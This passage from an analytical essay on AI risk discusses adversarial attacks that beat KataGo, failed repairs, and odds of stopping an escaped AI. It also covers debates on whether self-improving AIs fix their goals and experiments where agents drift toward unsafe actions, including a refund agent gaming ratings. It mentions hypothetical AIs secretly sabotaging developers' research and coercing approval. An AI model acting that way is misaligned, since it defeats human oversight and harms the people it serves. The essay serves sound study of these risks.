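In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan separate their argument about misuse from their argument that AI will change the economy slowly. They expect slow economic change because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. Their argument about misuse relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

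Kapoor and Narayanan cite the fuzzer as a precedent. It is a program that feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have searched for security holes on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because software maintainers have better access to their own software than attackers do. Language models can help defenders in the same way. But defenders also have to repair each hole and install the repair on every machine, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies aren't ready for this. The two expect a rough transition without much more investment.

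Defensive AI would help against misuse, and against an uncontrollable AI that attacked through computer networks. It would help less with accidents. A second system could watch the first for mistakes, but might well share the first system's blind spots.

#### Physical bottlenecks

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want more screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and tighter tracking of dangerous substances. The laboratory trial supports their view, since most participants failed even with a fully equipped laboratory. This objection is strong for biological misuse by novices, but it doesn't apply to harm that takes place entirely inside computers, such as theft, fraud or an accidental market crash.

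An AI that people can't stop would also need electricity, spare parts and somewhere to keep its computers. Karnofsky replies that it could operate machines remotely and get people to do the rest. The persuasion experiments only weakly support the idea that it could talk people into helping, because changing someone's view of a policy for a few months doesn't show that the person would work for an AI. Paying people would probably work better, and an AI that could earn or steal money could pay them without being especially persuasive.

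#### Whose side would the defenders' AI be on?

Karnofsky considers the possibility that many companies and governments will have their own AI and keep one another in check. He thinks this would not help if the AIs, including the ones people relied on for protection, shared goals and cooperated against people. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect people to remain in control of the systems they use, mainly because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth having.

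Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. If a conflict were like chess, people using AI against an AI would in practice be leaving one AI to fight another, and they would have to hope that theirs was both strong enough and trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that few real tasks are like chess, because speed and long calculation seldom matter so much. War may be an exception. They leave military AI, the most direct route from capability to power, out of their analysis, partly because so much of it is secret.

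## Could people defeat a stronger system through its remaining flaws?

People might defeat a stronger AI without an equally strong one of their own if they knew of a weakness it had never repaired. This is the best objection to the claim that an AI only has to be better than humans to be dangerous. A system can be superhuman on average and still lose nearly every time to someone who knows its blind spot, as has happened in Go.

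### A bad player that beat KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned by playing itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could have KataGo's neural network evaluate any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

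The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary trained against the repaired program found a more serious flaw.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary won in three stages.

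1. It placed a small group that looked lost, and KataGo surrounded this group with a chain of stones that looped round and joined up with itself.
2. It gradually surrounded the loop from outside, in one game over more than 100 moves.
3. It filled the last empty points next to the loop and captured the whole chain, which decided the game.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game it could have saved the loop at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

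KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the adversary when it searched 4,096 continuations before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. When it searched ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet a novice on the research team beat the adversary, which ranked at about a beginner's level on a public server.

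People can use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, and won again after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would beat almost anyone. *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, the researchers' later summary, describes the people who can win this way as amateurs.

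In a comment on that summary, KataGo's developer explained that loops are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. The results of its practice games were always correct under the rules of Go, but they covered only the games that KataGo played. If the flaw decided one practice game in 10,000, repairing it would raise the win rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to detect in a 400-game match. Yet KataGo loses nearly every game to an opponent that exploits the same flaw on purpose.

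Professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before either.

### Three attempts at repair

A person who knows about the trap can easily avoid it, so we might expect a superhuman program to learn to avoid it quickly. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

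KataGo's developer had already tried one of them. From December 2022, he had the program begin a small share of its practice games from positions with loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched 32 continuations per move. But after more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same version, even when it searched 4,096 continuations per move. The developer kept adding positions, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the versions from December 2023 and May 2024.

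For the next defence, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's weakness came from the design of its network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas and might therefore misjudge a large loop. The researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

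New adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | New attack | Continuations searched by the defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from loop positions, to December 2023 | A "gift" trap without a loop | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice from loop positions, to May 2024 | A larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | The last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
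| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A loop found by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | A loop in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

These figures include the computing power used to train the earlier adversary that each attack started from. The transformer's figure is so high because its training run was short. Adapting the existing adversary to beat the transformer took about 73 per cent as much computing power as training the transformer.

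In the gift trap, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking stones back. All the other attacks in the table use some form of loop. People see these loops as much alike and find them about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against another.

Ordinary improvement did not remove the flaw either. As the transformer program trained, it became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports somewhat better results with a network that combines both designs, but describes it as "more robust yet still vulnerable".

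The repairs did make attacks harder. The separate adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program won only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096 continuations instead of 512. Stopping any one fixed attack also took little computing power. Most of the computing power went into finding new attacks to practise against, which took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

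The sceptic is therefore right that self-correction stays incomplete in practice, even in a game with perfect rules. But the repaired versions of KataGo still played at a superhuman level against anyone who didn't know how to exploit them.

Researchers have since found a similar pattern outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a decoder, a program that identifies errors in quantum computers. An attacking program fooled it in 91.2 per cent of attempts. After the researchers retrained the decoder on such attacks, the same attacker succeeded in only 16.2 per cent. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

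*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that programs trained by self-play on small games, including simplified poker, did not recover from attacks that removed their legal moves, even with much more training. No ordinary opponent can remove legal moves, so this is weaker evidence about real conflicts.

### What the attackers needed

The attack on KataGo depended on several advantages that people might not have against an AI acting in the world.

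KataGo did not change while the adversary was learning to beat it. The adversary could also lose as often as necessary, because a defeat used up only computing time. It had little success against versions of KataGo that searched ahead until it had completed nearly 500 million of its 545 million training steps. Every game gave it a clear result to learn from. And KataGo played every game it was given, so the adversary could set up a loop again and again.

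Developers have most of these advantages before they release a system. They can freeze a copy, test it as often as they like and reset it after each failure. They can also examine its parameters, which the adversary could not. But they don't have the real situation to test it in, and a simulated company or power grid may not contain the circumstances in which a flaw matters, just as KataGo's practice games rarely contained loops.

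If a system had already escaped human control, a failed attempt to stop it could leave people unable to try again. Suppose each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of working, and each failure has a 20 per cent chance of preventing any further attempts. By the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section, people would have only about a 21 per cent chance of eventually succeeding. If failures never prevented another attempt, as they never did for the adversary, people would succeed sooner or later.

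People could reduce this risk by practising on a copy or a similar system. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same trap. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop a method on a public system and use it on a private one. After an escape, the developers would probably still have the system's old parameters to study.

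A system that kept improving itself would become less and less like the copy. In the Go results, the loop flaw persisted through years of training and a new network design, but the adversaries needed more training to beat each repaired version. This suggests that a general weakness can survive many changes, but the exact method of exploiting it has to change each time. People would therefore have to find new methods at least as fast as the system changed.

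### Winning with a head start

A weaker player can also win without exploiting a hidden flaw. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one, starting each game with two extra stones on the board. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts this advantage at about 18 points. Accounts of the match describe ordinary good play and don't mention the loop trap. In the second game, Shin followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications.

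The result surprised many people, including Shin, who had put his chances at about 10 per cent, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). He had studied KataGo for months, but he said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones (The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026)). Three games are too few to settle the matter, because a player with a 30 per cent chance in each game would win at least two of three about 22 per cent of the time.

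Without the extra stones, Shin thought that beating AI was currently impossible, as he said before the match in International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The world's best player needed a two-stone advantage, while Pelrine, who knew the trap, could give a program nine. (Pelrine's opponent was an older version of KataGo, without the later repairs.)

In a conflict with an AI, people would start with a much larger advantage than two stones, since they own the power stations, factories and weapons. Shin's match suggests that a head start can make up for a large difference in skill. But a Go player can see when the extra stones are captured, while an AI that was good at hacking might take over some of what people own before they know that a conflict has begun.

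### Could the system find its flaws first?

A system could try to protect itself by using the attackers' method. It could train an opponent against a frozen copy of itself and repair the flaws the opponent exploited. It would have better access to its own parameters than most outsiders, and losing to its own opponent would do it no harm.

The nine rounds of attack and repair were an experiment of this kind, although people designed it. Those rounds uncovered many variations of the loop, but not all of them. KataGo's developer thinks that the number of possible variations is enormous and that any one adversary tends to find one or two and then stop exploring. Faster search methods would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which does not have to train an opponent before looking for situations in which an agent fails.

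The system would only have to find and fix the flaws that its opponents could find and use in time. Suppose it has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find, and repairs 90. If people have independently found five of the original 100, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one of the five still works. If the system repairs 99, the chance falls to 5 per cent. When people are actively trying to stop a system, it can therefore matter a great deal whether the system has repaired most of its flaws or almost all of them.

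In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others. If people and the system search in similar ways, the system will tend to repair the flaws that people would have found first, so people's chances would be lower than in this example. People would do better to search differently from the system. The researchers who attacked KataGo succeeded by training an opponent that was unlike KataGo and was not meant to play well.

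A system might also protect itself without understanding its flaws. At one stage of training, the adversary began losing more often to an early version of KataGo while getting better at beating later ones. The team's expert thought that the early version made many defensive moves when it was ahead, and that some of them happened to save its stones even though it had not seen the traps. An AI that expected to have unknown weaknesses could similarly keep backups and avoid unfamiliar situations, though this caution would slow it down.

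### When a missing skill protects people

KataGo's misjudgement of loops helped its opponents only after somebody learned to exploit it. But a system's complete lack of some skill can protect people without any effort on their part, as long as the harm requires that skill and the system can't get it elsewhere.

Current language models have very uneven abilities. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, corrected most of its mistakes on logic puzzles but changed most of its right answers to expert-level exam questions to wrong ones. The coding agents behind the kitchen robot never got it to recognise the top shelf of the fridge.

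That weakness would prevent a harm that required the robot to find things on shelves, but not a theft from a bank's computers. A person or an agent might also have fixed the weakness by connecting the robot to a model that could recognise the shelf.

People can also fill gaps in a model's abilities. Its lack of manual skill gives some protection against novices like those in the laboratory trial, but not against a trained biologist.

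Some weaknesses that look serious do little to reduce the harm a system can cause. The models' false claims in the persuasion experiments were one example, though an opponent who could check those claims during the conversation might have used them against the model.

Flaws can also harm people who rely on AI for protection. If a company uses a model to detect intruders, an attacker who finds its blind spot has many of the advantages that KataGo's adversary had. The attacker may be able to buy the same product, test it in private for months and fail thousands of times before attacking the company.

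A skill that an AI system lacks may soon appear in a newer version. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had failed to take over the simulated network with industrial computers. A month later, the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded.

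## Would a system that corrects itself also correct its goals?

An AI system that fixed its own weaknesses would leave people fewer to exploit if they needed to stop it. But it might also correct its goals, so that it was no longer dangerous by the time people couldn't stop it. How likely this is depends on whether the process that improves a system's abilities also improves its goals.

Suppose a programmer makes a sign error in a chess program, so that training rewards defeats instead of wins. The program tests altered copies of itself and keeps whichever loses fastest. This will fix many flaws, such as overlooking a quick route to its own checkmate, and the program may become very good at losing. But none of these tests will reveal the sign error, because they all use the reversed reward to judge the copies.

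A commenter in a 2013 online discussion said that software can correct itself only if some part of it contains a correct definition of "correct" and that part controls the rest. The commenter guessed that such a definition would be fairly easy to write for performance and difficult for morality. This seems right, because we can time a program to see whether it has become faster but have no such simple test for kindness.

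However, people can supply part of the missing definition. Anthropic's agents reduced faults such as sycophancy in other models after people had decided these were faults and chosen tests for them.

### A flaw by whose standards?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI "will fix what it sees as flaws" in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that present AIs can't remake themselves at will because these systems understand their own parameters no better than people understand their neurons. But they expect an AI to eventually learn to edit its parameters or design a successor that is easier to understand. Since more intelligence helps with almost any goal, they think it would probably make itself smarter. They don't think this would make it kinder, just as becoming cleverer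 and more disciplined doesn't make a serial killer kinder.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on preferences about preferences. For example, a smoker would take a pill that removed his cravings only if he wished he didn't have them. They think that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably won't wish that it did, so it might be able to change its goals but have no reason to.

They also think that reflection could make a fairly good system worse. If developers managed to give an AI something like human curiosity, the AI might later replace it with a more efficient calculation of how much each new piece of information is worth. This would be a repair by the AI's own standards, but people might feel that something valuable had been lost.

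Some people have suggested tricking an AI into believing that it already has good goals, hoping it would then modify itself to match. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system able to rebuild itself so reliably could probably also detect the trick.

A system almost certainly has to judge its goals by standards it already has, so whether it would correct those goals depends on the standards. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that AIs by default have none of the machinery behind human motivation. That is less certain for language models, because they learn from human writing and from people's ratings. If training gave a model mostly decent standards and a few bad habits, then by the same argument it would use the standards to correct the habits.

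### Would a fallible system doubt its goal?

The opposing argument is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to notice that its goal was a mistake. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) considers an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to connect everyone to a supply of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He argues that this scenario is self-contradictory.

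1. An AI powerful enough to force this on everyone would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut its calculations short.
2. Its programmers tell it that the plan is violently at odds with what they meant, and that an error in its design has led it astray.
3. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
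4. No coherent system could know that it was fallible and act as if it were infallible.

Loosemore expects that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many considerations at once instead of obeying a single goal statement. It would also protect its "checking code", which compares its goals with what the programmers said they intended. He concludes that even the worst-designed AI of this kind would make itself safe. In a revised version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

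Loosemore also answers a well-known objection to code that makes a system consult its programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had warned that a system told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why a system with such code would rewire their brains without consulting them first.

A reply on LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, explains that Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't require the AI to think itself infallible. The AI would understand the protests and update its beliefs, so it would know that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would keep pursuing that goal because nobody had built it to want what its programmers want.

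This reply defeats the third step of Loosemore's argument whenever the system's goal doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. If the goal is only to raise dopamine levels, the programmers' protest is no evidence that the drip won't raise them.

People behave similarly towards the process that made them. Salib points out that natural selection gave humans their desires because those desires helped to spread genes. People have known this since Darwin, but few would give up the goal of not starving in return for more fertile descendants. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection has no intentions and can't object, but it shows that a fallible mind can learn what its goals were "for" without adopting that purpose.

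Loosemore is right about a different sort of system, one whose goal is to do what its programmers intend. For that system, the protest is evidence that it has misunderstood them, and knowing that it is fallible gives it a reason to stop and ask. The programmers could make checking part of the goal, with the same weight as anything else the system pursues.

But programmers have to build that goal correctly at the start. Even if the AI will one day understand them perfectly, it can't use that understanding to write its own starting instructions. Telling it to become good once it understands goodness doesn't avoid the problem, because the programmers must still get it to treat the right thing as goodness. A slightly wrong definition would give it a different goal, and it might later understand the error completely but have no motivation to correct it.

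Language models have made this timing problem less severe. They understand ordinary requests fairly well long before they are powerful enough to resist correction, so developers can use that understanding in training. They also lack the explicit goal statement that Loosemore blamed for the danger, as does the design he recommended. Neither fact guarantees that a model will act on what it understands. For example, the Anthropic agent made its resubmissions even though it called them a lottery.

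### A system that is unsure of its goal

Developers could also design a system to treat its goal as uncertain. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that people want its plan, which would then be worth 10 points to them, and a 20 per cent chance that the plan would be a disaster costing them 100. Going ahead has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

If asking first lowers the score by 1 point and always gets a truthful answer, the system can go ahead when people approve and do nothing when they don't. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so the system asks. Loosemore expected this behaviour, and it doesn't require the system's goals to change.

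The incentive to ask permission disappears as the system becomes more confident. Above 99 per cent confidence, the expected loss from a disaster is smaller than the loss from asking, so the system goes ahead without asking. A system that overrates its knowledge of people could therefore stop asking too early. This is a flaw in its ability, but it has the same consequences as a flaw in its aim. The system would have reason to repair it, since it would aim for accurate confidence.

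A mistake in how the system defines "what people want" is harder to repair. If it counts every "yes" as approval, even one it gets by threats, then threatening people is a good way to reach its goal. The uncertainty doesn't help, because the system is uncertain only about what people will say, not about whether a forced "yes" should count. If it could revise that definition too, it would need a further standard for judging the revisions. Without one, its goals might end up almost anywhere after many revisions.

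So Loosemore's argument holds for such a system only on matters the system is uncertain about. Developers don't have to specify every human value in advance, but they must specify what counts as evidence about those values, and they can't rely on the system to correct a mistake in that specification.

### Losing a goal by accident

A system may also change its goals without examining them. A language model's goals and abilities share parameters. For example, the parameters that help it write programs also affect whether it refuses to write a computer virus, so training meant to improve one can alter the other.

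The selection formula shows how this could happen. In a simple example, the quality of a system's aims has a score that the evaluator never sees. In each round, the developers make 100 altered copies of the system and keep the one with the best test result. The copies' aim scores vary around the current system's score with a standard deviation of one point. If test results are unrelated to aims, the chosen copy's aims are equally likely to be better or worse than the current system's. These random changes partly cancel, so after 100 rounds the score has typically moved about 10 points up or down (one point times the square root of 100 rounds).

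If copies with better test results tend to have slightly worse aims, with a correlation of −0.1, each winner's aims are about 0.25 points worse on average (0.1 × 2.51). Over 100 rounds, they get about 25 points worse. A correlation too weak to notice in a single round can therefore worsen the aims more over many rounds than chance does.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents that learn from their own experience become less safe. In one experiment, models based on Qwen2.5 trained themselves by inventing coding problems and trying to solve them. All of them did worse on safety tests afterwards. When the researchers tested two such models every ten steps during 200 steps of training, safety declined gradually. It declined even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

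Another agent, after training itself to operate a computer, no longer avoided clicking on phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords).

Agents can become less safe without any change to their parameters. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent repair software for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then put these notes in its prompt and asked it for harmful programs. In a separate experiment, a system spent 20 rounds improving its workflow, the sequence of steps in which it used a language model to write code.

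| What the agent changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its notes | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its notes | Complied successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Its workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Its workflow | Complied successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fixes were extra instructions. One told the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and the other told the workflow to pay attention to safety when combining answers. Both helped, but neither restored the original behaviour. Further safety training also only partly worked for one of the models that had trained themselves, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

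The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers independently and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed. A refusal contains no program, so the workflow will usually favour an answer that contains one. If the model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). This is close to the measured 5.6 per cent, although three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. The refusal rate could therefore have fallen without the language model becoming any more willing to do harm.

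Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The records, which the researchers wrote themselves, showed what an agent had done and how well people had rated it. The models then handled 40 new cases. None of them behaved unsafely without the records, but when they had them, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to more than 60 per cent of cases with actions that had earned good ratings before but were bad for the customer or the business. In one case, a person had been shot, and Gemini reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

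These changes can be sudden. In a run of 100 simulated conversations, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. A safety check after the fiftieth conversation would have found nothing wrong.

Some of what Shao and colleagues measured does not concern goals. Agents that wrote their own tools produced or used them insecurely in 65.5 per cent of cases, but this looks like poor programming. The fall in refusals is also only indirect evidence about goals. The coding agent's notes may have focused it on finishing the task without changing its underlying goals, and deleting them should restore its earlier behaviour. A change to the parameters is harder to reverse unless somebody has kept a copy of the old ones.

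The results show that learning to perform better can weaken a safeguard that nobody meant to remove. A loop that also rejected any version that refused less often than the last would have caught the changes in the table. But people would have to add that test, and no automatic test is right about every change.

### Would a system refuse to improve itself?

An AI might understand this danger too. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved version could threaten the original in the same way advanced AI threatens people. He posted the argument in 2023, Lawfare published it in 2024, and a reprint appeared in 2026.

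He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable one to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware the old one runs on, and the old one can't stop it. Giving both AIs the same goal may not help. If each AI's goal covers only the paper clips it makes itself, they will compete for metal, and the more capable one will win.

Training the successor with exactly the same scoring program would not be enough either, because a system may learn to value something that only happened to accompany a high score. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest. A paper-clip AI might similarly have learned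 to value bending metal, while its successor found casting more efficient and learned to value that. The original would regard such a successor as a failure, even though it made more paper clips.

To prevent this, the original would have to find its own goals among billions of parameters and check that the successor shared them. Salib thinks this is about as hard for an AI as for people. He argues that understanding the danger is easier than improving an AI, which is easier than ensuring that the improved AI has the right goals. An AI would therefore reach roughly human ability, recognise the risk and want to pause. He predicts that if the decision were left to AIs, progress would level off there for a time.

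Salib's argument doesn't require an AI to care about its own survival. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible could accept being replaced by a better paper-clip maker, but would still object to a successor that wanted something else. The argument fails, however, for a system with no lasting goals that a successor could threaten. A coding agent that aims only to finish its current task has no reason to object if that task is to improve a coding agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, rewrote their own code because that was the task they were given. Salib excludes from his argument systems that lack even a basic model of their own goals, though he calls using such tools to improve AI a serious danger.

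A system that could verify its successor's goals would also risk little by building one, as Salib accepts. It might not even need to be certain that the successor would keep its goal. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of reaching its goal as it is, and a successor would have a 90 per cent chance if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. The successor is worth building if the chance that it keeps the goal is above 40 ÷ 90, or about 44 per cent. If the AI already had an 85 per cent chance of success, that threshold would rise to about 94 per cent. Salib's argument is therefore strongest when the AI is already likely to reach its goal, and weak when it is likely to fail or be shut down.

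An AI could also start with improvements that seem unlikely to affect its goals, such as faster chips, better software tools or copies of itself that it deletes after each task. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would be rivals, and that even a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. He accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but says that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. An AI whose owners were already buying faster chips might not need to build one. A backup of the old version would offer limited protection, because a successor with different goals would not want it restored.

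Developers can also train AI systems to improve AI. A model that refused would score badly, and its developers would retrain it or use another. Claude already does much of this work at Anthropic. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs with goals of their own and some choice in the matter. But GPT-4 could already explain the risk he describes, and later models have helped build their successors anyway, so a model that can explain a danger won't necessarily act to avoid it.

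Salib recognises that people may try to build more powerful AI whatever the existing AIs prefer. He suggests that a few capable AIs might then cooperate to stop them by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. This might delay a more powerful system, but AIs that secretly sabotaged their developers' work would already be out of human control.
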